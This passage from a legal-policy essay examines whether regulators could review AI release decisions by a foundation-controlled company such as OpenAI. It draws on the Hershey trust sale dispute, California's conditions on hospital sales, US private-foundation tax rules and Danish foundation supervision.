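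Not for Private Gain replies that building AGI is a means to the mission and must give way when the two conflict. It quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The defense also assumes that OpenAI is more careful than its competitors, but the April letter cites press reports that OpenAI had cut back its safety testing and had not given its safety team the computing power it promised. If the worry is that a Chinese company will win, OpenAI could lend its staff and computers to another American developer. Chan Loui similarly told McLean that a charity that can no longer fulfill its purpose should come as close to it as possible, which might mean giving its resources to a developer it trusts more.

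These replies are stronger when a regulator challenges a restructuring than when it challenges a single release. A restructuring is rare and hard to undo, and the regulator can spend a year examining the company's record. To condemn one release, a regulator would have to show that humanity would have been better off if OpenAI had waited, which requires predicting what its competitors would have done in the meantime. A court would probably defer to directors who had made that prediction honestly. A regulator that substituted its own prediction for theirs would be conducting an expediency review.

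The advocates' best way around this is to ask why the directors acted instead of how dangerous the model was. Suppose the Safety and Security Committee's minutes record that the staff wanted two more weeks of tests, and that the committee refused because a competitor's launch would take customers. The regulator could argue that the committee had put sales ahead of the charitable purpose, without having to prove that the model was unsafe. Courts are used to deciding such questions of loyalty. That is probably why Not for Private Gain's claim about dangerous releases includes the words "for commercial reasons".

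This version would not catch directors who sincerely but wrongly believed that the model was safe. Directors could also reply that revenue pays for safety research, so a commercial reason was also a mission reason. The settlement partly rules out that reply, because it bars the company's directors from weighing shareholders' financial interests in safety and security decisions. But Not for Private Gain (2026) complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had not publicly explained which decisions it puts in that category. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether choosing a launch date is one of them.

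## Hershey: the attorney general, the blocked sale and the company's own conduct

In July 2002 the board of the Hershey trust set out to sell the chocolate company, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, went to court to stop it. The case can be cited both for and against the view that foundation regulators police operating decisions. Fisher objected because a buyer might close factories and dismiss workers, which are operating decisions, but he was challenging the trustees' decision to sell.

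### A sale within the trustees' powers

In 1918 Milton Hershey gave the trust most of his fortune, including control of the company. The trust's deed gives the trustees "full power and authority" to invest in securities that they consider safe, and it does not oblige them to keep the company. By 2002 the trust had 77% of the votes in Hershey Foods, as the company was then called, and the shares made up more than half of the trust's wealth, according to the appeal ruling in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002). The trustees wanted to diversify, and their investment adviser testified that the portfolio was twice as risky as that of a typical college or independent school.

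Sitkoff and Klick's day-by-day account of the dispute cites press reports that Attorney General Fisher's own staff had urged the trustees in December 2001 to diversify. After the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the planned sale on July 25, 2002, residents of Hershey organized rallies and put up signs reading "Don't Shut Down Chocolate Town". Fisher met several trustees on August 6 and asked them to find another way to diversify, but the next day the trustees decided to go ahead with the sale.

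On August 12 Fisher invoked his *parens patriae* power and asked the Orphans' Court, the division of the county court that handles trusts, to make any sale subject to its approval. Eleven days later he asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the trustees from committing to a buyer while the court considered the matter. He conceded that the trust should diversify, but argued that it did not need to do so within weeks.

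### What the Orphans' Court held

Judge Warren Morgan heard the parties on September 3 and granted the injunction the next day. His written opinion, which Colins attached to the appeal ruling, gives charity regulators much broader authority than they are usually said to have. The trustees had argued that they owed loyalty only to the school. Morgan answered that property given to a charity is to some degree public property, and that the public shares in the social and economic benefits of a charitable trust. He concluded that the attorney general may ask whether a trustee's use of a power is "inimical to the public interest", even when the deed authorizes it.

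Suppose the Tarn Foundation wants to sell Tarn Chocolate at a high price and build more children's clinics with the money. The sale would serve the foundation's purpose, but on Morgan's reasoning the regulator could still object because of what the buyer might do to the town around the factory.

Fisher's main witness was Richard Zimmerman, a former chief executive and chairman of Hershey Foods. He testified that a buyer would probably cut duplicated jobs and then close the less efficient plants, perhaps starting with the main Hershey factory, which was almost a hundred years old. Zimmerman had publicly opposed the sale a month earlier, but Morgan still found him persuasive, and added that a court need not be "blind and deaf" to what had happened after other mergers. Morgan's opinion contains no estimate of how many jobs would be lost. He held that Fisher did not have to show that the harm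 was certain, because the injunction would only delay a sale, whereas nobody could undo a completed one.

Morgan also had doubts that fit more easily into ordinary trust law. He thought the trustees might have abused their discretion, because the school did not need the money:

- The trust's president had testified in 1999 that its income exceeded the school's costs in almost every year of its history.
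- In the same proceedings, officers of the trust and the school had sworn that the accumulated income was more than enough to run the school forever.
- Pennsylvania exempted trusts created before 1999 from the duty to diversify, which the trustees' consultant did not know.
- Nobody had explained why the trustees could not sell some shares and keep control.

In 1999 the trustees asked the Orphans' Court to let them use some of the trust's surplus for an institute to study the problems of needy children. The court refused because it found that the institute was not what the Hersheys had intended. This was an intervention at step 3 of the scale, over the use of money for the trust's purpose. Three years later the same court treated the unspent money as a reason to doubt that the trustees should sell the company.

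Morgan wrote that Attorney General Fisher could investigate and act because the sale appeared "excessive and unnecessary for any foreseeable needs of the Trust". The decision would therefore be much less useful to a regulator dealing with a charity that was short of money. Morgan expected few similar cases, since hardly any trust controls one of the country's largest companies.

### What the appeal court left undecided

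The Commonwealth Court, which hears appeals in cases the state government brings, upheld the injunction on September 18 by four to one. The trustees had argued that an attorney general has no authority to block a lawful sale in order to protect the general public. Colins, writing for the majority, called this question important but "not the focus of our review". He asked only whether Morgan had "apparently reasonable grounds" for a temporary order, found that he did, and told Morgan to decide the dispute itself within 30 days.

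Judge Pellegrini, who dissented, thought the court had to answer the question first. In his view, the precedents Morgan cited allowed an attorney general to enforce the founder's wishes for the trust's beneficiaries, in this case the school's children. He found nothing in them or in Pennsylvania's statutes that let the attorney general pursue other goals for the general public. Otherwise, he warned, the attorney general could become "fully involved" in the decisions of every charity in the state. He would have let Fisher argue, once an agreement was signed, that its terms violated the deed.

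Morgan never gave a final ruling on the sale because the trustees abandoned it first. Late on September 17, the night before the appeal decision, they voted 10 to 7 to reject every bid. The highest was $12.5 billion from Wrigley, the chewing gum maker, which had promised to keep the local factories open. If the trustees had accepted it, Morgan could have considered making that promise a condition of his approval, as some regulators do with hospital sales. The case would then have reached step 5, conditions on the company's conduct, but it ended at step 4. In October Morgan lifted the injunction but ordered the trustees to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any future plan to sell control. In November Fisher announced that the seven trustees who had voted to continue with the sale were leaving the board.

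The phrase "inimical to the public interest" is therefore weaker authority than its later fame might suggest. It comes from a trial judge who was deciding whether to keep the existing situation in place for a few weeks and needed to find only that Fisher had raised substantial legal questions. The appeal court neither adopted nor rejected the principle.

### What the market thought of it

Sitkoff and Klick used the episode to measure how much the trust's control cost shareholders, and how much Fisher's intervention added to that cost. They did this with an event study. They first estimated, from the 100 trading days before the announcement, how Hershey's shares usually moved with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. For a given day, they then subtracted the expected movement from the actual one. The difference, called the abnormal return, is the part of the movement that the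 general market does not explain.

| Date in 2002 | News | Closing price, previous day and that day | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 25 | The planned sale becomes public | $62.50 to $78.30 | +25.5% |
| September 4 | Morgan grants the injunction | $75.60 to $72.51 | −4.7% |
| September 18 | Investors learn that the trustees have rejected all bids | $73.81 to $65.00 | −11.8% |

Sitkoff and Klick conclude from the first of these movements that the company was worth $2.7 billion more when it was for sale than under the trust's control. The trust's share of that was about $850 million, or 15% of its wealth. They blame the trustees for not getting this value out of the company earlier, and the attorney general for making the loss permanent.

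A study of one company on three days could easily mistake chance for a pattern, so Sitkoff and Klick tested their results in several ways. Some of Hershey's competitors also rose unusually on July 25, but adding them to the calculation reduced Hershey's abnormal return only to 22.6%. Sitkoff and Klick also checked how often Hershey's shares moved sharply without any news of a sale, using 600 randomly chosen days from other periods. Compared with those days, the movements on July 25 and September 18 were far too large to be plausible accidents. The fall on the day of the injunction was not clearly unusual by that standard, and the shares recovered more than half of it the next day.

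The court order Fisher obtained had a small and uncertain effect on the share price, and the large fall came after the trustees' own vote. His lawsuit must have influenced that vote, but so did the protests, and the chairman of the board had received death threats. Share prices therefore cannot settle the charge against Fisher, because they do not show how much of the loss was due to him and how much to the town's anger.

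The dollar figures also look too high. Sitkoff and Klick applied the 25.5% gain to the company's market value after the shares had jumped, but the gain is relative to the lower price before the jump. Applying it to the earlier value gives about $2.2 billion for all shareholders and somewhat under $700 million for the trust.

Sitkoff and Klick admit that some of the jump may reflect a control premium, the extra a buyer pays for control of a company. The buyer's managers might even have overpaid because they wanted to run a larger company. They argue that the trustees should still have taken the money, whatever the buyer's reasons. This is convincing as a complaint on behalf of the trust but less convincing as evidence that society lost billions, because an overpayment only moves money from the buyer's shareholders to Hershey's. Sitkoff and Klick also note that Hershey's shares returned to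 the level of the sale period about a year later, though shares in other chocolate companies rose similarly.

Share prices also leave out what workers and residents gained from keeping the company as it was. Sitkoff and Klick calculate that each of Hershey's 13,700 workers would have had to value blocking the sale at more than $199,000 to outweigh the shareholders' loss. The loss to the school's children is harder to estimate. Sitkoff and Klick concede that another $850 million would have made little difference to the school's daily operation, since the trust was not spending all the income it already had. The school had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963.

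The study is good evidence that blocking the sale of a company can be expensive. But investors were pricing a change of owner, so it is poor evidence of what it would cost for a regulator to hold back an unsafe product.

### The law that followed

Within weeks, Pennsylvania's legislature passed a bill based on Fisher's position, and the governor signed it on November 6, 2002. According to Sitkoff and Klick, if the attorney general objected to a sale of control, the first version required the trustees to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the sale was necessary to keep the company economically viable. The trustees also had to show that the sale would prevent a significant loss of trust assets or avoid harm to the charitable purpose.

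An amendment of 2004 softened this considerably. The present text is in Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Prudent investor rule* (2021). It applies to a charitable trust that has most of its beneficiaries at a principal location in Pennsylvania and holds more than half of the votes in a publicly traded company that it received from its founder. The Hershey trust fits this description closely. Before the trustees complete any transaction that would end their voting control, they must do two things:

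- notify the attorney general at least 60 days in advance;
- have the company give its employees in Pennsylvania at least 30 days' notice.

The attorney general can delay the sale by going to court within 30 days of receiving the notice. If he does not, the trustees may complete it after the 60 days. He now bears the burden of proof in court. He must show that the sale is more likely than not unnecessary for the company's future economic viability. He must also show that the court has to prevent it, either because the trustees would otherwise breach their duties as prudent investors or because the sale would impair the charitable purpose.

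A judge applying this test would have to examine how the company's business is doing to decide whether it needs a new owner. If the judge approves the sale, Pennsylvania's existing rules on severance pay and labor contracts after takeovers also apply to the company. These rules govern how a company treats its workers, so the statute comes close to step 5. But the legislature set them in advance, and they take effect only if the trust gives up control.

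Another, broader clause requires trustees making "investment and management decisions" to consider a company's economic impact on the community where the trust's beneficiary is located. This could cover how they vote their shares. If the trustees were about to re-elect directors who planned to close the Hershey factory, the attorney general might ask whether they had considered the effect on the town, and a court could fault them if they had not. However, the clause only requires trustees to consider that impact, and it covers only one community's economy, so it would not apply to a customer in Ohio who became ill from eating the chocolate.

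### Land, pay and terms of office

The attorney general's choice of what to investigate matters more because others cannot easily intervene. The school's alumni association had accused the trustees of conflicts of interest for years. In 2006 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court confirmed that the association had no standing to sue them, according to Sitkoff and Klick.

Successive attorneys general have investigated the trust since 2002. Their office reached a settlement in 2003 to limit self-dealing, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Critics Question Whether AG Office Demands Will Reform Hershey Trust* (2016). In October 2010 Attorney General Tom Corbett opened an investigation into the trust's purchase of a golf course next to the school. The trust had paid $12 million for the money-losing course in 2006. The Washington Times (2016) reported that the chocolate company's chief executive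 at the time was among several dozen local investors in the course.

Robert Reese, a former board member, alleged that several trustees also had a stake in the course and that the trust had paid several times its appraised value. Kathleen Kane, who inherited the case, found no breach of duty and considered the price reasonable given the school's long-term plans for the land. Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees* describes her 2013 agreement with the trustees. The agreement limited their pay and travel expenses and required them to give notice of larger land deals. It also barred them and their families from contributing to candidates for the two offices that would supervise them, attorney general and judge of the county's Orphans' Court.

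These terms belong at step 1, accounts and self-dealing. Other terms of the 2013 agreement belong at step 3. The school had to admit only poor children who lacked adequate care from a parent, take pupils with a wide range of academic ability, and run its program all year. The attorney general was telling a charity in some detail how to carry out its purpose, but the chocolate company had no part in the school's program.

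In 2016 Kane's office investigated whether the trust had complied with the 2013 agreement, and negotiated a new one. *Hershey Trust agrees to changes amid allegations of corruption* (DuVall, 2016) reported that the new terms came shortly after a $23 billion takeover bid for the company failed. Five trustees had to leave by the end of 2017, and the rest could serve for at most ten years. The agreement capped most trustees' pay at $110,000 a year, or $80,000 for those who also sat on the company's board. According to the office's press release, which FOX43 (2016) published, the investigation "was not related to The Hershey Company". The agreement expressly preserved the trust's right to vote all its shares, including in the election of the company's directors.

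Even so, the two agreements affected the company's board. Both allow no more than three trustees to serve on it at a time, and the 2016 agreement also bars the school's president and the trust company's chief executive. Fortune (2016) reported that three of the five departing trustees represented the trust on the company's board. These terms concern how the trust exercises its control, so they belong at step 4. They moved the trust further from the company's management, toward what Hansmann and Thomsen call managerial distance. A regulator who wanted the trust to police Hershey's products would probably have sought closer involvement.

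Critics thought the attorneys general had been too lenient even on financial matters. A commentator in The Chronicle of Philanthropy wrote that the 2013 agreement "had no teeth" and that its successor was probably worse. The office had needed three agreements in 13 years to deal with self-dealing and trustees' pay, which charity regulators understand, so it may not be able to judge food safety well.

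### Factories and recipes

Hershey, still under the trust's control, announced in February 2007 that it would close a third of its assembly lines, lay off 1,500 workers and open a factory in Mexico, according to Sitkoff and Klick. Local newspapers expected the area to lose 3,000 jobs. Zimmerman had predicted much the same harm from the sale that Fisher blocked.

Neither the injunction nor the new statute prevented the closures. Morgan had ordered the trustees not to sell, but had placed no duty on the company, which could have closed its oldest factory the day after his ruling. The statute's notice rules did not apply because the trust kept its voting control. To use Morgan's reasoning against the closures, an attorney general would have had to challenge an act of the trustees, such as a vote for directors who favored the plan. The phrase "inimical to the public interest" is broad enough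 to cover such a vote, because voting shares is a use of a trustee's power. But Morgan had stressed that a sale was irreversible and that the school did not need it. A vote for directors is different, because trustees have to vote for someone and can replace the directors at the next election.

A case about the closures would also have been much harder to judge. In 2002 Morgan could treat job cuts as a harm and weigh them against a sale that the school could do without. He did not have to decide whether the cuts would be good business, and Zimmerman accepted that they might make the combined company more profitable. If the sale did not happen, the company would carry on as before. In 2007 the merits of the cuts would have been the main question, so a judge would have had to decide whether the old assembly lines could compete and, if not, what Hershey should do instead. That would have been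 direct review of an operating decision (step 6). In 2002 Morgan reviewed an ownership decision because of its likely effects on operations, and he could predict those effects without taking responsibility for running the business.

People who object to Hershey's products have used other routes, and neither of the following complaints depends on who owns the company. Customers sued Hershey for allegedly misleading them about its Reese's Halloween pumpkins, but lost in September 2026 because the judge found that they lacked standing (Eastlake, 2026, *Lawsuit claiming Hershey misled consumers dismissed*). Brad Reese, a grandson of the inventor of the Reese's peanut butter cup, used social media to accuse Hershey of changing the recipe. The company denied it but said it would bring back the classic recipe in 2027 (Gioino, 2026, *‘You can’t trust the Reese’s logo’*).

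The 2002 case would be most useful to a regulator if an AI foundation planned to sell control of its company to a less careful developer. The regulator could call witnesses on how the buyer tests its models, as Fisher called Zimmerman on how a buyer would treat the factories, and could ask a court to stop the sale until they had testified. A model release by a company the foundation already controls would be much harder to challenge, because there would be no sale for the court to stop.

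## Conditions on hospital sales and the federal tax rules

When a nonprofit hospital in California is sold, the state's attorney general can require the buyer to keep the emergency room open for ten years, and can go to court if the buyer closes it. This is the best evidence that American charity regulators sometimes police operating decisions. Federal tax rules, by contrast, tend to separate a foundation from the business it owns, and almost none of them concern what the business does.

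### California's power over hospital sales

Under the California Corporations Code, a nonprofit that operates or controls a health facility needs the attorney general's written consent before it transfers control or a material amount of its assets. Replacing enough directors to shift voting control counts as a transfer. The attorney general must first hold a public meeting in the hospital's county, and normally has 90 days from notice of the deal to consent, consent with conditions or refuse.

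Most of the factors the statute lists, such as a fair price and proper use of the proceeds, would be familiar to any charity regulator. But the attorney general may also consider whether the deal would significantly affect the community's access to health care, and whether it is in the public interest. The statute therefore states outright the kind of public-interest test that Judge Morgan had to derive from general principles in the Hershey case.

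Attorneys general know little about the businesses they supervise, so the statute also lets them hire experts, at the parties' expense, to assess the deal and later to monitor whether the parties keep to the conditions.

But the law covers only transfers, and it exempts those in the "usual and regular course" of the nonprofit's activities. A nonprofit that keeps its hospital but closes the emergency room does not need consent under this statute, just as Hershey did not need its foundation regulator's consent to close factories in 2007.

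### The Daughters of Charity hospitals

The Daughters of Charity Health System, a Catholic nonprofit, ran six hospitals and nursing facilities that were losing millions of dollars a year. In October 2014 it agreed to sell them to Prime Healthcare, a for-profit chain, over strong opposition from a hospital workers' union. The attorney general, Kamala Harris, conditionally approved the sale in a February 2015 letter to the system (California Attorney General, 2015). One condition required Prime to keep running the facilities for their current purposes for ten years (Becker's Hospital Review, *Prime Healthcare sues California Attorney General over failed hospital deal*). Prime withdrew in March and blamed the conditions (The Source on Healthcare, *Daughters of Charity Gets $250M to Stay Afloat*, 2015).

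A New York investment firm, BlueMountain Capital Management, then offered to manage the hospitals for 15 years, with an option to buy them after the first three. Harris approved this deal in December 2015. Her conditions, which the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Kamala D. Harris Grants Conditional Approval of Daughters of Charity* (2015) summarizes, were detailed:

- Four hospitals had to provide acute care and emergency services for ten years, and a fifth, St. Vincent in Los Angeles, for five.
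- St. Vincent had to have at least eight emergency treatment stations, and Seton Coastside, a nursing facility, at least 116 beds.
- All six facilities had to keep serving patients on Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people with low incomes.
- They had to provide charity care, meaning free or cheaper treatment for patients who cannot pay, at historical levels.
- The facilities had to receive $180 million in capital improvements.
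- Substantially all of the 7,000 jobs had to continue, with comparable pay and duties.
- Each facility had to report to the attorney general every year on its compliance.

Before deciding, Harris's office held six public meetings and obtained five impact statements from an independent health care expert. The conditions belong at step 5 of the scale, which covers conditions on conduct attached to an approval. A regulator with the same power over Tarn Chocolate could have specified how many testing machines each factory needed.

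The system took the name Verity Health System, remained a nonprofit and filed for bankruptcy in August 2018, less than three years into the conditions. Its facilities met different fates:

| Facility | Condition of December 2015 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| O'Connor and Saint Louise | Acute care and emergency services for ten years | Santa Clara County bought them in 2019 |
| St. Francis | Acute care and emergency services for ten years | Prime bought it in 2020 |
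| Seton | Acute care and emergency services for ten years | AHMC, a hospital company, bought it in 2020 |
| Seton Coastside | At least 116 nursing beds and 24-hour emergency services for ten years | AHMC bought it with Seton |
| St. Vincent | Acute care and emergency services for five years | It closed in January 2020 |

St. Vincent closed almost a year early. A sale condition can require a hospital to keep its emergency room open, but it doesn't provide the money to do so. The system was losing money before Harris imposed any terms. Her terms may have helped drive off one buyer and burdened the next, but nobody can know whether Prime would have kept all six facilities open without them.

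### What happened in court

Prime sued Harris in 2015, accusing her of refusing to approve the sale on reasonable terms because Prime had rejected the union's demands (Prime Healthcare, 2015). In an early ruling, a federal judge found that Harris had exercised a right the statute gave her, and noted that it did not require her to give reasons for her conditions (Courthouse News). He let Prime amend its claims, but later dismissed the last of them because Prime had not shown that Harris discriminated against it (Becker's Hospital Review, *Judge dismisses Prime Healthcare’s suit against former California AG over failed hospital*).

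The attorney general's discretion is therefore very wide. Harris had also blocked Prime's charitable foundation from buying Victor Valley Community Hospital earlier. Legal Newsline's *Calif. AG won't sign off on sale of hospital* reports that her office explained that refusal in a one-page letter saying the sale was not in the public interest. But Prime's defeat only moderately supports the conditions themselves. Prime had withdrawn before any of them took effect, and its surviving claim was about unequal treatment, so the judge did not have to decide whether ten years was too long.

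Harris's successor, Xavier Becerra, did worse in bankruptcy court, where a judge must also consider creditors and whether anyone will buy the hospital at all. In 2017 Judge Ernest Robles rejected Becerra's attempt to block the sale of a closed hospital, and a district judge upheld the ruling (Maclachlan, 2017, *Judge rejects attorney general's bid to block sale of closed hospital*). That October the California Legislature responded with *Assembly Bill No. 651* (2017). The review law now applies whether or not a facility is operating. The act also gave the attorney general an explicit right to court orders enforcing his conditions and to recover his legal costs.

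Robles also handled Verity's bankruptcy. When Becerra tried to postpone the sale of two hospitals to Santa Clara County, the judge refused because he thought a delay would probably "reduce the availability of healthcare services to the public", according to KFF Health News' *California Attorney General And Santa Clara County Face Off Over Sale*. Becerra wanted to protect access to care, but the judge thought that enforcing the state's terms would damage it.

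In July 2020 Becerra consented to the sale of St. Francis to Prime, again with conditions. Verity objected that three of them, on charity care and community benefits, were too burdensome, and Repertoire (2020) reported that Robles overruled Becerra's objections to going ahead with the sale. But the day after the judge's order, Prime and Becerra agreed on the disputed conditions, including an annual commitment to charity care, according to a filing published by the California Attorney General. Becerra therefore obtained a promise about how the hospital would operate despite losing the ruling. Prime may have preferred a settlement to the risk of an appeal.

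In its purchase agreement for Seton, AHMC committed to honor the conditions until December 2025. The California Attorney General later cited that commitment in a complaint over the hospital. Conditions can therefore outlast both the nonprofit that accepted them and its bankruptcy, but whether they do may depend on what a later buyer will promise.

### Why it worked for hospitals

The hospital cases show that American charity regulators sometimes reach step 5. Under the statute, which is part of California's nonprofit corporation law, the attorney general can control how a commercial buyer operates for years after the sale. The parties can refuse the conditions, as Prime did in 2015, but only by giving up the deal.

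Defenders of restraint could reply that California needed a special statute, which suggests that general charity law did not already give the attorney general this power. That inference is reasonable, though legislatures sometimes pass statutes to set procedures and deadlines for a power that already exists. Defenders of restraint could also point out that running a hospital, unlike making chocolate, is a charity's own work, but advocates of the purpose argument would say the same of OpenAI's business.

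Harris's conditions were also unusually easy to check. An inspector can count 116 beds, and a hospital's old accounts show how much charity care it had provided. California already licensed hospitals and had a settled understanding of what counted as acute care and emergency services. Independent experts could advise on how many beds a community needed, and Harris had months to consult them.

She did not decide how well doctors should treat their patients. An AI developer's promise to run listed tests before each release, or to employ a certain number of safety researchers, would resemble the bed count. Deciding that a particular model was too dangerous to release would be more like forbidding a surgeon to perform a particular operation, and none of the Daughters of Charity conditions went that far. The regulator would also need an approval to attach the promise to, as California and Delaware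 had when OpenAI restructured.

### What federal law asks of a private foundation

Federal tax law divides charities into public charities, which typically draw support from many people, and private foundations, which usually depend on one family or company. Many organizations with "foundation" in their names are not private foundations under tax law. In 1969 Congress imposed special taxes on private foundations and their insiders to discourage certain conduct. Three sections of the Internal Revenue Code matter most to a foundation that owns a business.

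Section 4941 bans most transactions between a private foundation and insiders such as its directors, even when the terms are fair. If a director of the Tarn Foundation, a private foundation, sold it his house at half the market price, the sale would still be illegal self-dealing. He would owe a tax of 10% of the amount involved for each year until he undid the deal, and a further 200% if he failed to undo it in time. The law allows reasonable pay for necessary professional services.

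Section 4943 generally limits a private foundation and its insiders to a combined 20% of a company's voting stock, or 35% if unrelated people have effective control. A foundation that receives more as a gift usually has five years to sell the excess. The Hershey trust can keep its majority because tax law treats a school as a public charity.

In 2018 Congress added an exception for wholly owned companies that give away their profits. It was written with Newman's Own in mind, the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation. The main requirements are:

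- The foundation owns all the voting stock and did not buy it.
- The company pays the foundation all its net operating income, after taxes and reasonable reserves, within 120 days of the end of the year.
- No major donor or member of a major donor's family is a director, officer, employee or contractor of the company, or owes it money.
- Most of the foundation's directors are neither directors nor officers of the company, nor relatives of a major donor.

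Tarn could meet all of these requirements and still sell bars that contained lead. The last two would even further separate the foundation's board from the people who decide whether to test the cocoa.

Another exception, for businesses related to the foundation's charitable work, involves more scrutiny of operations. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has to consider what the company does and how that contributes to the charitable purpose. A museum's restaurant can qualify because it lets visitors stay longer. But the test concerns the kind of business, so a restaurant with unsafe food handling could still qualify.

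Section 4944 taxes investments that jeopardize the foundation's charitable purpose. The IRS asks whether the directors used ordinary business care and prudence when they made the investment, given the foundation's financial needs. If Tarn's founder gave the shares to the foundation, this section generally does not apply, because the directors did not choose the investment.

The IRS can also revoke an organization's tax exemption if it stops pursuing charitable purposes, but it normally treats the activities of a separately run corporate subsidiary as the subsidiary's own. None of these rules gives the IRS a reason to examine how the company treats its customers.

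Because the 20% limit prevents most private foundations from controlling a sizeable company, American attorneys general have had few opportunities to police a foundation-controlled company. A lack of American cases is therefore weaker evidence of a legal limit on their authority than a similar lack would be in Denmark, where such control is common.

### Why these rules do not cover OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity. OpenAI (2025) wrote in a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general that its founders had thought a public charity would be the most effective vehicle for the mission. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why the foundation still qualifies as a public charity after the restructuring. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the nonprofit's latest tax filing,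 and the report also describes it as not private.

The classification depends on small sums. A charity can qualify by getting at least a third of its support from the public, measured over five years. According to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the nonprofit's public share was 86.75%. Of its $8.9 million in total support since 2020, $7.7 million was gifts and the rest was investment income. Gifts in 2024 came to $4,433. The test counts only income, so the value of the nonprofit's stake in the company did not matter.

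Dividends count as investment income, so they could change the result. On the 2024 figures, the nonprofit's public support would have fallen below one third if its investment income over the five years had exceeded about $15.4 million. A 0.01% dividend on a $167 billion stake would exceed that. Profits from selling shares do not count, so the Foundation could raise billions that way without affecting the test. It could also seek more gifts, or rely on a fallback test that requires only 10% public support and other evidence.

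As a public charity, the Foundation is not subject to the 20% limit or the tax on risky investments. It faces a milder rule on self-dealing, which taxes insiders who receive more from the charity than they give in return but allows fair transactions. It also does not have to pay out 5% of its assets each year, and *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2026) lists this among critics' complaints. A 5% payout on assets of $167 billion would be more than $8 billion a year. The Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025.

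The stricter rules that some critics want could weaken the Foundation's control of the company. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors, so its voting power would be far above 20%. The exception for wholly owned companies would not apply, because other investors share in the profits and the two boards overlap almost completely. Unless the IRS accepted that the business was related to the mission, the Foundation would have to give up most of its votes and so lose its power to replace directors who neglected safety.

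OpenAI's 2024 federal tax return, which Altman signed three weeks after the restructuring, lists the company's work among the nonprofit's charitable accomplishments. The examples include the free release of a reasoning model, o1-mini, and outside experts' testing of the video generator Sora. An attorney general could quote the return to argue that the company's releases are part of the charitable purpose, even though the IRS has no rule for judging whether those releases were safe.

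## Denmark: what the Business Authority reviews, and what it has left to company boards

The Danish Business Authority supervises foundations that control companies under the Act on Commercial Foundations, which Parliament passed in 2014. It has strong powers over a foundation's board and has used them in cases about loans, fees and grants. The Authority is not known to have judged, under that act, how a controlled company makes or sells its products, though it has had many opportunities because Danish foundations control so many large companies.

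### Powers over the foundation's board

Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* contains the act as it stood in March 2025. The Authority's main powers are these:

- It can order a foundation's management or auditor to correct a breach of the act or the charter, and can demand the information it needs for its work.
- It can appoint investigators, at the foundation's expense, to examine how the board runs the foundation.
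- It can remove board members who have disgraced themselves or proved unsuitable, and can reduce fees that are too high.
- It can order larger or smaller grants if their size threatens to violate the charter.
- It decides whether the board may change the charter, or take extraordinary steps that could make the charter impossible to follow or put an end to the foundation.

The Business Authority can order a correction only if there has been a breach, and it addresses the order to the people who run or audit the foundation, not to the company. Feldthusen (2026), in *Et rids over udviklingen i de civil- og skatteretlige regler*, lists public supervision of legality among the main results of Denmark's foundation legislation. The government that proposed the 2014 act also saw the Authority's role as supervising legality, and explained that it was not to assess whether management's business decisions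 were expedient. This limit applies even to decisions by the foundation's own management, which are much closer to the Authority's supervision than those of a company's managers.

The Authority can find out more about a company than it can act on. Suppose that the Tarn Foundation were Danish and that newspapers reported lead in Tarn's chocolate. Investigators may demand from the foundation's management any information relevant to assessing the whole group of companies, so they could probably ask for the test results. But the Authority could give the foundation orders only if the foundation's board had broken the act or the charter.

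The Authority also gets information from foundations' auditors. Auditors must tell the Authority at once if they have reason to think that a foundation's managers may be liable for something that affects the foundation, affiliated companies, creditors or employees, a list that does not include customers.

The rule on extraordinary steps comes closest to covering the company's business decisions. A foundation's board needs consent to "undertake or contribute to" such steps, so the rule could apply if the board helped the company make an enormous acquisition with borrowed money. An AI foundation might also need consent for a release so dangerous that lawsuits could bankrupt the company and leave the foundation with nothing. But the Authority would then be protecting the foundation's survival, which is step 2 of the scale (preservation of assets), so the rule would not cover a dangerous product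 that made money.

The Authority can only demand an explanation when a foundation departs from good practice that the law does not require. Foundations must state whether they follow a national committee's recommendations on governance and, if not, why. In a minister's answer published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, the Authority called the recommendations a kind of soft law that foundations follow voluntarily.

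### When running the company is part of the purpose

Many Danish charters give a foundation both an activity purpose, which concerns the business, and a distribution purpose, which concerns the grants. The Hempel Foundation's charter puts the business first, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation must give its companies a stable basis. Such provisions might seem to widen the Authority's review, because the Authority can correct breaches of the charter, and a foundation's board arguably breaches such a charter by letting the company be run badly.

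The Authority has sometimes described the board's duty in demanding terms. While discussing conflicts of interest in another answer published by Folketinget, it said that the board must ensure that both purposes are promoted "as well as possible". It was explaining that board members and staff must keep irrelevant interests, including their own, out of the foundation's affairs, and it went on to discuss when a foundation may buy services from a board member's company. It did not claim a right to decide which business strategy would promote the purpose best, although the phrase, taken literally, would allow it to fault a board for any business decision short of the best one.

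The 2026 bill from Denmark's business minister (Erhvervs- og konkurrencekraftsministeren) would add a sentence to the act requiring the board to realize the purposes in the charter, "including" through grants. That word could be used to argue for more intrusive supervision, because it implies that grants are not the only way to serve the purpose. A board that took no interest in its company could then breach the act as well as the charter. The Authority would still have to show that the board had failed to pursue the purpose, so a board that had pursued it unwisely would have a good defense.

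The requirements of the activity purpose probably matter more than how the law describes the duty. A purpose of continuing and developing a company mainly protects the company. If Tarn's managers wanted to save money by shipping untested bars, that purpose would give the Authority little reason to object unless a scandal was likely to ruin the business. The board might even cite the purpose as a reason to avoid an expensive recall.

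A founder who cared about AI safety could write a more specific charter, such as one that barred the foundation's board from keeping company directors in office if they had released a model without certain tests. The Authority could check whether the company had run the tests without deciding whether the release was wise. There is no known Danish case of the Authority enforcing such a clause, but doing so would fit the ordinary wording of the act.

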